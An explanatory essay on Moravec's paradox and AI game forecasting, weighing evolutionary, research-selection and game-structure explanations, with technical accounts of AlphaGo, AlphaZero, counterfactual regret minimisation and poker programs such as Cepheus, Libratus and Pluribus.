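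*Mind Children* also says that the brain encodes a billion years of experience. Erdil points out that genes can't store that experience in detail. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections. Evolution must therefore have shaped the brain's general design and the way it learns, and each person must learn most of the details.

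A machine might then also learn from experience how objects behave. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that it could in theory do so without a body, although a body would make the problem much more manageable.

Another defence is that language models have not mastered language as people have. Children learn to reason about simple physical things before they learn anything abstract, and *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) argues that their later abilities depend on the earlier ones. Language models have many of the complex abilities without the simple ones, which the paper suggests is why they are unreliable. Even if that is correct, it doesn't help much with forecasts about games, because a program that plays well enough reaches a game milestone whatever simpler abilities it lacks.

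### Rising water

In 1998 Moravec illustrated the argument with what he called a landscape of human competence. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks. Computers are like water slowly flooding the land. The water had begun to cover the lowlands about half a century earlier and had just reached the foothills. He expected it to cover the peaks by about 2048.

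Diplomacy belongs partly in the foothills, because players have to plan moves, and partly on the peaks, because they have to win one another's trust. Angry Birds didn't exist in 1998, but Moravec's *The Universal Robot* hints at where it would go. Its examples of knowledge that took millions of years to evolve include knowing how hard to throw a stone. Choosing the angle and speed of a bird in a slingshot seems to call on similar knowledge, although the player looks at a screen and doesn't have to control a throwing arm.

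If that is right, both games depend partly on skills that Moravec expected machines to find hard, so his view doesn't predict which game AI should master first. A program that mastered Diplomacy before Angry Birds would surprise someone who ranks games by how easy they are to learn, but it would not be evidence for or against Moravec's view.

### Three claims with the same name

People use "Moravec's paradox" for at least three different claims:

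- **Inverse:** the harder a task feels, the sooner machines will master it.
- **Unrelated:** how hard a task feels says nothing about when machines will master it.
- **Perception and movement only:** people underrate the difficulty of seeing and moving, but felt difficulty is a fair guide to other tasks.

The table shows when AI should master each of six games under each claim. The measure of felt difficulty is conscious mental effort. As a rough judgement, chess and Go demand the most, poker and Diplomacy are in the middle, and Angry Birds and a casual game of football (soccer) demand the least.

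| Game | Inverse | Unrelated | Perception and movement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Early | No prediction | Middle |
| Go | Early | No prediction | Middle |
| Poker | Middle | No prediction | Early |
| Diplomacy | Middle | No prediction | Early, but late if social skills are underrated too |
| Angry Birds | Late | No prediction | Late if judging falling objects counts as perception, otherwise early |
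| Football | Late | No prediction | Late |

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) states the paradox roughly as the claim that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. But even board games fit this claim poorly. Checkers is simpler than chess for people, and machines mastered it first. The checkers program Chinook consistently beat the human champion from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

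The inverse claim also depends on how we measure what people find hard. Professional footballers train for many years, so if we measure difficulty by years to mastery, the claim implies that machines should have mastered football early, along with chess.

The claim that felt difficulty and machine difficulty are unrelated is harder to test, because any single order is compatible with it. If the claim is true, though, the pairwise agreement between an easiest-first ranking and the real order should average about zero over many games. Erdil argues against the claim because he thinks brains and artificial neural networks work in fundamentally similar ways, so tasks that are hard for one should tend to be hard for the other. In his view, we don't see this clearly because natural selection improved some human skills far more than others.

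Moravec's comparison of reasoning with perceiving and acting best fits the claim about perception and movement. In 1998 he also put social interaction among the skills hardest for machines, and *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* likewise lists socialising and recognising emotions as easy for people and hard for machines. Adding social skills moves Diplomacy from one end of the table's last column to the other. Forecasters therefore have to say which skills count as underrated before they see which games AI masters, or the claim can fit almost any result.

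Recent work with robots supports Moravec's claim about movement. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, had nine leading language models control real robot arms on six object-handling tasks. The models could direct the arms, but not precisely or efficiently enough to finish the tasks in a practical number of actions. These models write fluently, so the gap Moravec saw between reasoning and movement had not closed. But they were general-purpose models, and a robot designed for one sport might do much better.

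### When the bar is the best player

In *Mind Children*, Moravec held machines to an adult's standard at checkers and only a one-year-old's at perception and movement, yet the one-year-old's standard was harder for them to meet. How hard a task feels to people can mislead a forecaster even more when the standard is the best player in the world.

Beginners soon do well at Angry Birds, so people think it is easy. They may do well because they have been watching things fall since infancy, with brains that evolution has made good at learning from what they see. If so, a beginner at Angry Birds is already very skilled compared with a machine that starts from nothing, and the best player adds practice and planning to that skill. A beginner at chess starts with much less relevant skill.

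Programmers can also meet a low standard with crude methods, such as firing straight at an unprotected pig. Those methods won't beat the best player, and programmers can't simply ask good players how they play so well.

Erdil suggests that people overlook this because they tend to judge how hard a task is by how much better the best people are at it than everyone else. Skills that evolution has refined for a long time look easy because they vary little from person to person, while research looks hard because skill at it varies enormously. Erdil turns this into a rough forecasting rule: the wider the gap between the typical person and the best person with the same amount of training, the sooner machines should master the task.

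The results of the AIBIRDS contests don't fit this neatly. If people were all about equally good at Angry Birds, a program that passed the typical player should soon have passed the best one, but the best human entrants were still ahead two years later. The entrants had probably practised by different amounts, so this is not a fair test of Erdil's rule. Still, it suggests that people differ quite a lot at the game, perhaps because it depends on planning several shots ahead as well as judging how things fall. Evolution may help explain why a typical player was hard for a machine to match, but not why the best players were so much harder to beat.

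## The view that the paradox reflects what researchers chose to study

Most of the evidence for Moravec's paradox consists of examples, such as computers that played good chess and robots that could barely stack blocks. In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that these examples can't establish a general pattern, because AI researchers did not choose them at random.

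### Narayanan's argument

Narayanan's target is the inverse version of the paradox, that tasks people find hard are easy for AI and the other way round. He says that nobody has ever tested it, although prominent researchers repeat it as fact. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot one against the other. The result would depend on which tasks went into the sample. When AI researchers say the paradox holds, Narayanan argues, they are thinking only of problems their field finds interesting. These are his examples of the four possible kinds of task:

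| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Tic-tac-toe, measuring how bright an image is | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve tasks that are easy for both people and computers every day without anyone remarking on it. Researchers tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both because they make so little progress on them. Most of the attention goes to tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Football is a good test of progress because people can play it, which shows that it can be done. Web search is in some sense easy for computers, but companies keep paying to improve it because it saves people so much work.

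If researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both, the remaining tasks will make it seem that the two have opposite strengths. Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes what researchers consider worth working on and can't be used to predict which tasks will be easy or hard for AI next.

He thinks that believing the paradox does harm, because it leads people to expect that AI will soon run companies or governments, and to feel safe from the effects of robots although a breakthrough in robotics could come at any time. He finds it more useful to ask whether a domain is closed, like chess, or open, like law. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once whether it won, but nobody can give a program instant, accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments. He also doubts that society needs to predict AI's abilities, because new technology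 spreads slowly enough for people to respond after it arrives. Factories, for example, took 40 years to replace steam with electric power.

The distinction between closed and open domains doesn't help much in ranking games. Go, poker and Angry Birds are all closed, with fixed rules and a score. Only Diplomacy, where players have to persuade one another, is partly open.

An earlier essay, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, attributes the paradox more to memory than to what researchers study. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Nobody finds it memorable that people and computers can both add single digits, so the surprising cases come to mind first. The essay concludes that there is probably little or no correlation between what is hard for people and what is hard for computers. Both kinds of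 selection may occur, with researchers studying the mismatches and everyone else retelling the most surprising ones.

### A worked example

To illustrate how strong the effect could be, suppose there are 1,000 tasks, 250 of each kind, and researchers study 40% of the tasks on which people and machines differ but only 4% of those on which they match.

| Kind of task | All tasks | Studied tasks |
|---|---|---|
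| Easy for both | 250 | 10 |
| Easy for people, hard for machines | 250 | 100 |
| Hard for people, easy for machines | 250 | 100 |
| Hard for both | 250 | 10 |

In the full set, half of the tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and so are half of those that are hard for people. How hard a task is for people therefore doesn't help predict how hard it is for machines. In the studied set, 91% of the tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, compared with 9% of those that are hard for people. The correlation, which can range from -1 to 1, is 0 for all tasks and -0.82 for the studied ones.

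Selection could even make a positive correlation between human and machine difficulty look negative. Suppose instead that 400 tasks are easy for both people and machines, 400 are hard for both, and only 100 are of each mismatched kind. People who expected machines to struggle with the same tasks as they do would be right 80% of the time. But at the same rates of study, researchers would study 16 tasks of each matching kind and 40 of each mismatched kind, so the correlation would be 0.6 across all tasks but -0.43 across the studied ones. With these numbers, the correlation across studied tasks is negative whenever researchers are more than four times as likely to study a mismatched task as a matching one.

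Nobody knows the real numbers, but *CogToM* (2026), a test of whether language models can work out what people believe and feel, offers a small example. On most types of question, the models' accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed, which the paper uses as a measure of difficulty for people. On a smaller group of question types, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time but the models scored only 30% to 80%. The paper cites Moravec's paradox when discussing this smaller group, and someone who heard only about that group would get the wrong idea of the whole test.

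### Same skill or different skills

Researchers have now made at least one measurement of the kind Narayanan asked for. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (September 2026) gave 100 puzzles of five kinds to people and to three AI models. They measured difficulty by how long people took and how much text the models generated while reasoning. Among puzzles of the same kind, those that took people longer also tended to require more reasoning from the models, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. But across all 100 puzzles the correlations were negative, from -0.51 to -0.32, mainly because arithmetic puzzles were the hardest kind for people and the easiest for the models, while mazes were the hardest for the models and fairly easy for people.

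This supports Narayanan's point that the choice of tasks matters, since five other kinds of puzzle might have given a different overall result. But it also suggests that an inverse pattern between skills can be real.

A reader of the essay on the availability heuristic had proposed a way this could happen. People can understand very complicated images but can handle only a few symbols at once. On an imaginary scale from 0 to 10, in vision they might find level 8 easy and level 9 hard, but in handling symbols they might find level 0.5 easy and level 1.5 very hard. A machine that reached level 5 in both would fail at images that people find easy and solve symbol problems that they find very hard. Within each skill, though, problems that are harder for people would also be harder for the machine.

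If this view is right, how hard games feel to people should be a better guide for forecasters when the games are similar. Machines mastered checkers before chess, as most people would have guessed. Go and Angry Birds require such different skills that how hard each feels to people may not help much in predicting which is harder for a machine.

### Which games people leave out

Surveys don't include questions about when AI will master tic-tac-toe or matching pairs, the children's game of remembering where face-down cards are. A short program that stores every card it has seen would beat most people at matching pairs. Both games are easy for people and computers, which is what people expect, but neither appears in any record of forecasts.

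Games that are hard for both people and machines are rarer, partly because people judge play by comparison with other people. The best human player counts as good at a game even if their play is far from perfect. Playing Go perfectly on a full-sized board would be hard for both, but it isn't one of the survey milestones. Game designers also remove many games that are hard for both before researchers see them. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that games designed for people are by definition ones that at least some people can learn and enjoy.

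Angry Birds is memorable because a child can play it and programs still lost to adults at a conference. The contest organisers also helped keep it in the mismatched group by making the levels much harder just as programs were catching up. People usually compare Angry Birds with Go because they already know the surprising result, so the comparison is a poor test of the paradox.

Some researchers deliberately choose tasks that are easier for people than for AI. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* gives "easy for humans, hard for AI" as a design guideline for its puzzles. The foundation's next test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of simple video games without instructions. The designers considered a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level the first time they saw it. They also aimed for levels that random moves would solve no more than once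 in 10,000 tries.

In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.5% on these games. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In about six months, games that were easy for people had become easy for AI too.

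The earlier scores partly reflected how the test was run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories.

### Do researchers avoid what is hard for both?

Narayanan's account depends on researchers neglecting tasks that are hard for both people and machines. They do neglect some, but many of the field's best-known projects began with such tasks. The essay on the availability heuristic lists protein folding as hard for both, yet one of its readers could already point to the success of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

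Many test makers also look for hard problems. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, contrasts his foundation's puzzles with other tests made of "Ph.D.-plus-plus" problems. A test like that can measure progress only if machines can't yet pass it, so its problems start out hard for nearly everyone.

Once machines solve such a problem, it moves into the group that is hard for people and easy for machines, and people may cite it as another example of the paradox. The conclusion that a list of examples seems to support therefore depends on when someone made the list.

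Some of Narayanan's own examples may be in the wrong group. One reader of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that published his essay, objected that "hard" can mean needing a lot of practice, taking a long time or being unpleasant. The reader counts football as hard for most people because it takes years to learn, and web search as slow but easy for anyone who can read. If the reader is right, football was hard for both people and AI, and web search is easy for both, yet researchers have worked on each for decades. That would weaken Narayanan's claim that researchers ignore tasks that are hard for both or easy for both.

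### Real cases of underrated skills

Other readers thought Narayanan had attacked a claim Moravec never made. One said that the paradox was never meant to cover every task, only to point out the irony that a simple computer can play chess but can't fill a dishwasher.

Another said the real comparison is between abstractions and physical reality. A computer can store a chess position in 32 bytes, but no amount of data fully describes a flower. This would make perception and movement hard for machines whichever tasks researchers chose to study. The argument applies less clearly to Angry Birds, because the blocks and birds exist only inside a computer, which describes them with a limited set of numbers. A program in the contest, however, has to work from a picture.

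Selection can also make a pattern look more common than it is, even if every example is true. A forecast that people made before they knew the outcome would be good evidence that they underrate a skill. The 2016 survey included such a forecast for folding laundry. The date by which it gave an even chance of success passed years ago, but Il Post's *Una cosa che i robot proprio non sanno fare* (2026) still described the task as something robots really can't do.

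The missed 90% forecast for Angry Birds is weaker evidence, because people picked it out afterwards from a list of 32 tasks. Even if researchers' 90% forecasts come true nine times out of ten, a long list will usually contain a miss or two. One miss doesn't show that researchers generally underestimate how hard it is for AI to learn skills that feel effortless to people.

A broader sample of games gives stronger evidence. Ying and colleagues began with the most popular games on Apple's App Store and the PC game store Steam. They kept 100 that players could enjoy within a few minutes without specialised knowledge, which ruled out games such as poker, and had a language model build simplified versions. Seven general-purpose AI models and 106 people played them for two minutes of game time each.

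The best model averaged 8.5% of the median human score. The models scored less than 1% of that median on 30% to 40% of the games, though they beat it on a handful of simple ones. They did about as badly on puzzle and turn-based games, so slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap.

Researchers' preference for surprising failures is therefore unlikely to be the only reason we know about games that are easier for people than for AI. The study still can't show an inverse relation, because it left out games that take people years to master. It also provides little evidence about what a program built for one of these games could do.

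### Whether a biased set can still be useful

Forecasters rank only problems that people care about, so a pattern among those problems could help them even if it doesn't hold for tasks in general. In the first worked example, always guessing that a studied task is easy for machines if it is hard for people, and hard for machines if it is easy for people, would be right 91% of the time.

They lose most of that advantage when they forecast what comes next. All the tasks that machines have not yet mastered are in the two groups that are hard for machines, and the example gives forecasters no way to tell which of those tasks machines will master first.

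In December 2024 Erdil used his version of the paradox to predict that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering and much of high-level management before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. The solution of the cycle double cover conjecture fits the prediction about mathematics, but it also fits Narayanan's view, because mathematics is a closed domain where people can check a proof exactly. Management would better distinguish between the two views because it is open-ended. Erdil expects AI to automate much of it before plumbing, while Narayanan's argument gives no reason to expect that.

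Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, extends Erdil's reasoning to more than 19,000 tasks from a US government database of what workers do. AI researchers didn't choose these tasks because they found them interesting, so the list avoids the bias that Narayanan describes. Three AI models rated each task on four factors, such as how much people vary in their ability and how much training data exists. Management, science and technical jobs were rated the easiest to automate, and maintenance, farming and construction the hardest. Schaal did not measure what AI could do, so the results are a detailed forecast that people can check later and don't yet show that Erdil's rule works.

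### Computer vision after 2012

Vision was once a standard example of something that was hard for machines. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data, made programs much better at recognising objects in pictures. Narayanan points out that people then stopped using vision to illustrate the paradox. If people drop examples once machines succeed at them, the paradox will always seem to hold.

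He also notes that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before Moravec published *Mind Children*, but these ideas still needed fast graphics chips, which AI researchers began using much later. Someone who used the paradox in 2011 to predict that object recognition would stay hard for decades would have been wrong almost immediately.

But vision did come late, as Moravec's view implies. Erdil observes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't match people at outlining every cat in a photograph until the 2010s. The need for faster chips also fits Moravec's argument that seeing takes far more computing than reasoning does. He didn't claim that machines would never see. Still, the history of vision shows that knowing a skill will come late is a poor guide to how many years remain before machines gain it.

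## The view that a game's structure decides, with Go and poker as its case

Moravec explains the order in which machines master games by how human brains evolved, and Narayanan by what researchers find interesting. A third view looks only at the games. On this view, a game falls early if it has four properties, however it feels to the people who play it:

- an exact and fast simulator
- discrete moves, so that a program can list every option and compare them
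- a clear score, which settles who won
- unlimited self-play.

Chess and Go have all four. Poker seems to have them too, but many researchers thought its hidden cards put it in a different class.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible games. Chess has about 10¹²³. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo played by examining only a tiny fraction of these games. One neural network, the policy network, suggested moves worth considering, and another, the value network, estimated who was winning without playing the game out.

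DeepMind trained the networks in three stages:

1. **Copying people.** The policy network learned from 30 million positions on an online Go server to predict the move an expert had played. It was right 57% of the time.
2. **Self-play.** The network then played against earlier versions of itself. A win counted as 1 and a loss as -1, and training made the moves from won games more likely. The new network beat the old one in more than 80% of games.
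3. **Judging positions.** When the value network trained on human games, it memorised who had won them and did badly on new ones. Positions from the same game look alike and share one result, so the network needed many separate games. DeepMind had the program play itself 30 million times and took one position from each game. The network's error on new positions was then almost as low as on those it had trained on.

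During a match, AlphaGo searched through many possible continuations. At each step of the search, it followed the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of the continuations that have gone through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. For a move with a P of 0.6, P / (1 + N) starts at 0.6 and falls to 0.1 after five tries. The search therefore begins with the moves the policy network rates as most probable and goes on to others if their results are poor.

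When a continuation reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged two estimates of the position's value. One came from the value network, and the other came from the result when a simpler program, which took two millionths of a second per move, played the game to the end. AlphaGo then updated Q for every move in the continuation. When its time was up, it played the move it had tried most often.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. People had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away.

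### What AlphaZero needed to know

AlphaZero, which started from random play, did without the human games and the fast playouts. It has a single network that gives both the move probabilities **p** and an estimate v of the result. After each game, training reduces this quantity:

(z - v)² - **π** · log **p**

Here z is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, -1 for a loss) and **π** is the share of the search that went to each move. The first term is large when the network misjudged who would win. The second is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search favoured. (A further small term keeps the network's weights from growing too large.)

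Silver and colleagues report that they told AlphaZero only the rules of each game, the grid shape of the board, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on how long a game could last. The table shows what each of the four properties contributed and what a programmer would face without it.

| Property | How AlphaZero uses it | The problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, fast simulator | In training it explores 800 continuations before every move | Errors build up, and the program picks moves that work only in its own model |
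| Discrete moves | The network gives a probability to each of 362 moves in Go or 4,672 in chess | The program has to sample from a continuous range and may miss the best option |
| Clear score | Every finished game shows how far the network's estimates were off | Someone has to invent a measure of success, and a high score may not mean good play |
| Unlimited self-play | It played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours | The program depends on records of human games |

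AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), using the same settings as for Go except for the amount of random exploration. It played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, without losing one. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Each game needed its own training, however. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. But DeepMind developed the method for Go, and it then worked on two other games with the same four properties, which is good evidence for the structural view.

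### What experts said about poker

In 1995 the computer scientists Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, argued that it was no accident that chess had good programs and poker had hardly any. Chess players are uncertain only about future moves, while poker players are also uncertain about the present position, which the standard search methods can't handle.

Koller and Pfeffer built a system that could solve small games of this kind. Solving a game means finding a strategy that does as well as possible against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Older methods listed every complete plan a player could follow, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. In a toy version of poker with eight cards, the first player has 3⁸, or 6,561, plans. Koller and Pfeffer's method described that player's strategy with only 33 numbers.

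They thought it unlikely that anyone would completely solve real poker, and in 1997 they put this more strongly. In *Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research*, Billings, Papp and colleagues (1998) quote them on solving games like full-scale poker: "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so".

This left open whether computers would eventually beat professionals at poker, because a program can beat every human at a game that nobody has solved. Koller and Pfeffer made that point about chess in 1995, and they believed that programs could learn to play games like poker well too. They suggested treating similar hands as the same and solving the smaller game that results. Later poker programs used much the same method.

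Billings and colleagues, at the University of Alberta, wanted to build a poker program that could play at world championship level, but they didn't say by when. They agreed that chess methods were no help, but they also said good poker programs were lacking because researchers had been so successful with chess and checkers that they overlooked other games. This explanation is closer to Narayanan's view than to the structural one.

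Limit hold'em is Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Its two-player form has about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible situations, fewer than checkers, yet researchers solved checkers in 2007 and two-player limit hold'em only in 2015. Hidden information may explain the delay, but so may the later start of poker research. Arthur Samuel was working on a checkers program around 1950, while serious academic work on poker programs began in the 1990s.

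Once researchers started, they made steady progress. By 2003 the Alberta group had approximated the best strategy for two-player hold'em by shrinking the game by a factor of 100 billion. *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-Scale Poker* (Billings et al.) reported that the resulting programs could beat strong players. In 2007 the group's program Polaris narrowly lost to two professionals over 2,000 hands. Route Fifty (2007) reported that people still had an advantage, partly because a computer can't read faces, but that computers were catching up. Polaris narrowly won a second match in 2008.

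### Why ordinary search fails

A chess position is worth the same however the players reached it, so a program can search forward from it, ignoring the earlier moves. In poker, the value of a bet also depends on what the opponent believes, which in turn depends on how the player would have acted with other cards.

Suppose it is the last round of betting and the pot holds $100. You are equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and you can bet $100 or check (bet nothing). Your opponent, who has a middling hand, can call or fold if you bet. Calling risks $100 to win $200, so it pays if more than a third of your bets are bluffs.

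- If you never bluff, the opponent folds whenever you bet, and your unbeatable hands win only the pot.
- If you always bet, half your bets are bluffs and the opponent calls every time.
- If you bet every unbeatable hand and half of the worthless ones, exactly a third of your bets are bluffs, and the opponent gains nothing by calling or by folding.

The last plan is the best one against a good opponent. The right way to play a worthless hand is therefore to bet it with a particular probability instead of always making the same move. A program can't find that probability by searching forward from the worthless hand alone, because the probability depends on how often the player bets with the unbeatable hand.

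Bluffing came out of Koller and Pfeffer's calculations, which involved no psychology, though people tend to think of it as psychological. In the eight-card toy game, the first player's best strategy was to bet often with high cards, never with middling ones and fairly often with the lowest.

### Regret matching

Cepheus, DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, the best-known poker programs of the next decade, all found such probabilities by keeping track of regret. For each action, regret is what the action would have earned minus what the player actually earned. The program adds up these differences over many rounds. Under a rule called regret matching, it then plays each action in proportion to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero:

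probability of action a = R⁺(a) / sum of R⁺ over all actions

R⁺(a) is the total regret for action a if that is positive, and zero otherwise. If no action has positive regret, the program chooses each with equal probability.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss -1. Suppose you play rock and lose to paper.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff against paper | -1 | 0 | 1 |
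| Regret (payoff minus the -1 you got) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability in the next round | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If you then play scissors and lose to rock, you add 1 to the regret for rock, which would have tied, and 2 to the regret for paper, which would have won. The totals for rock, paper and scissors are now 1, 3 and 2, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

If two programs play each other like this for long enough, each program's average probability for every action approaches one third. No opponent can beat that strategy on average. Programs normally keep the average because the probabilities may keep swinging from round to round.

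### From one decision to a whole game

A poker hand involves a series of decisions, and a player never knows exactly which situation they are in. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which researchers introduced in 2007, therefore keeps a separate set of regrets for every decision point. A decision point is everything a player can see at that moment: their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. The program repeats three steps:

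1. Two copies of the program play each other, using their current probabilities at every decision point.
2. At each point, the program works out what each action would earn on average over all the hands the opponent might hold. It gives more weight to hands with which the opponent would have bet as they did. The method is "counterfactual" because it assumes that the player was trying to reach this point, even if they rarely do.
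3. The program adds the new regrets to the totals and uses regret matching to set the next probabilities.

If regret per round shrinks towards zero at every decision point, it also shrinks towards zero for the whole game. In two-player poker, the players' average strategies then approach an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy. The memory the method needs grows only in proportion to the number of decision points. By 2012 researchers had used it on simplified versions of limit hold'em with up to 38 billion decision points.

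Full limit hold'em for two players has about 14 trillion decision points, counting equivalent hands once. In January 2015 Michael Bowling's group at Alberta announced that its program Cepheus had essentially solved the game. Cepheus used a variant of the method that resets negative regret to zero after every round, so that the program can try an action with a poor record again as soon as it proves useful. According to IEEE Spectrum, earlier versions of the method would have needed roughly 262 terabytes of memory. The group compressed this to about 11 terabytes and ran 200 computers for 68.5 days.

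Against Cepheus, a perfect opponent could win about one thousandth of a big blind, the forced bet that players use as a unit, per hand. Bowling's group called the game essentially solved because a lifetime of play is too short to detect so small an edge. Someone who played the perfect counter-strategy 12 hours a day for 70 years, or about 60 million hands, would still have a one-in-twenty chance of ending up behind.

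Carnegie Mellon University's *Solution to Simplest Poker Game Is Just the Beginning* quotes Tuomas Sandholm, who led a rival group there. He said the game was the first of its kind played competitively by people to be essentially solved, though he also counted it among the simplest forms of poker.

Cepheus doesn't model its opponents, although Billings and colleagues thought in 1998 that a program had to do so to succeed at poker. When Bowling's group put Cepheus online, it beat even the best fifth of regular visitors by 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A professional hopes to win about 50 thousandths per hand from a weaker player.

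### Re-solving the current part of the game

No-limit hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets, is far too large for Cepheus's approach. Researchers usually followed Koller and Pfeffer's method, which was to group similar hands, allow only a few bet sizes and solve the smaller game. But an opponent may bet an amount that the smaller game leaves out, and the program then has to treat it as a different amount.

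A better answer is to wait until the players reach a particular part of the game and then solve that part again in more detail. Chess programs have always worked this way. In poker this can go badly wrong, as rock-paper-scissors again shows. Suppose a program assumes that the opponent has already chosen rock, paper or scissors, each with a probability of one third. All three replies then earn the same on average, so the program may always play rock. An opponent who notices will always play paper and win.

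DeepStack and Libratus avoided this problem by requiring that the opponent do no better against the new strategy than against the old one, whatever cards they held. The opponent then gained nothing by changing how they played earlier in the hand.

DeepStack re-solved its situation at every decision but looked only a few actions ahead. Beyond that, a neural network estimated how much each possible hand was worth to each player. This network served the same purpose as AlphaGo's value network, but it had to account for all the hands both players might hold and how likely each was. Eleven professionals completed 3,000 hands against DeepStack, and it beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

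Libratus, built by Sandholm and Noam Brown at Carnegie Mellon, worked out a rough strategy for the whole game beforehand and refined it during play. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won by 0.147 big blinds per hand. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* credits the result mainly to nested solving, the repeated refinement of the strategy as a hand went on. Libratus needed a supercomputer, but the same paper presents a program that needed only an ordinary four-core processor to beat two earlier top programs, because it could stop its calculations before the end of the hand.

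Pluribus played six-player poker in 2019, also starting from a rough strategy it had learned by playing against itself. It looked only a few moves ahead and allowed for several ways each opponent might play after that. Over 10,000 hands against professionals, it won an average of about 0.048 big blinds per hand. Self-play is guaranteed to produce a strategy that doesn't lose on average only in two-player games, so nobody could have been sure beforehand that the approach would work. It seems to have worked partly because poker gives players little chance to cooperate.

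### Did poker fall early?

People sometimes say that AI mastered poker earlier than experts expected. That depends on the experts, and on what they meant by mastering it.

| Forecast | What happened | Was poker early? |
|---|---|---|
| Koller and Pfeffer, 1997: nobody is likely ever to solve full-scale poker | Cepheus essentially solved two-player limit hold'em in 2015 | Yes for that version, but the result doesn't cover no-limit or six-player games |
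| Billings and colleagues, 1998: a world-class program is worth aiming for | Programs reached that level between 2008 and 2019, depending on the version | They gave no date |
| Route Fifty, 2007: computers are closing in | Polaris narrowly beat professionals in 2008 | No, about on time |
| Survey by Grace and colleagues, 2016: an even chance within three years | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 | No, about on time |

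AI therefore mastered poker when the survey predicted, and was early only by Koller and Pfeffer's statement, which was about solving the game. Experts in the 1990s made hardly any forecasts about AI beating people at poker that could turn out wrong.

The survey result also depends on the version of poker. Libratus won at two-player no-limit hold'em less than a year later, but the survey asked about the World Series of Poker, whose main event starts with full tables.

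### Stratego

Stratego is a harder test of the structural view. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board, and then they take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. The first player to capture the opponent's flag wins.

Stratego has all four properties. Its moves are discrete, its result is clear, and a computer can simulate it exactly and play it against itself any number of times. Yet AI mastered it years after poker and Go. DeepMind's program DeepNash (2022) ranked in the top three on a popular online platform but fell short of the best players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes industry research efforts that took years, dozens of people and millions of dollars' worth of computing. It suggests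 that Stratego may be the only classical game in which AI had failed to beat people despite so much effort.

The amount of hidden information can explain this. A hold'em player can have any of 1,326 pairs of cards, so a program can consider every pair the opponent might hold. A Stratego player can arrange their pieces in more than 10³³ ways. The methods that worked for poker need more computation as the number of possibilities grows, and at 10³³ they need too much to be usable.

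Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, doesn't try to consider every arrangement. Before each move, it does the following:

1. A network that has studied Ataraxos's games against itself guesses what the opponent's hidden pieces might be, and produces a sample of likely arrangements.
2. For each possible move, Ataraxos plays the game forward from these arrangements, up to 40 turns ahead, and estimates the results.
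3. It raises the probability of moves that did well and lowers the rest, but only by a limited amount, and then picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

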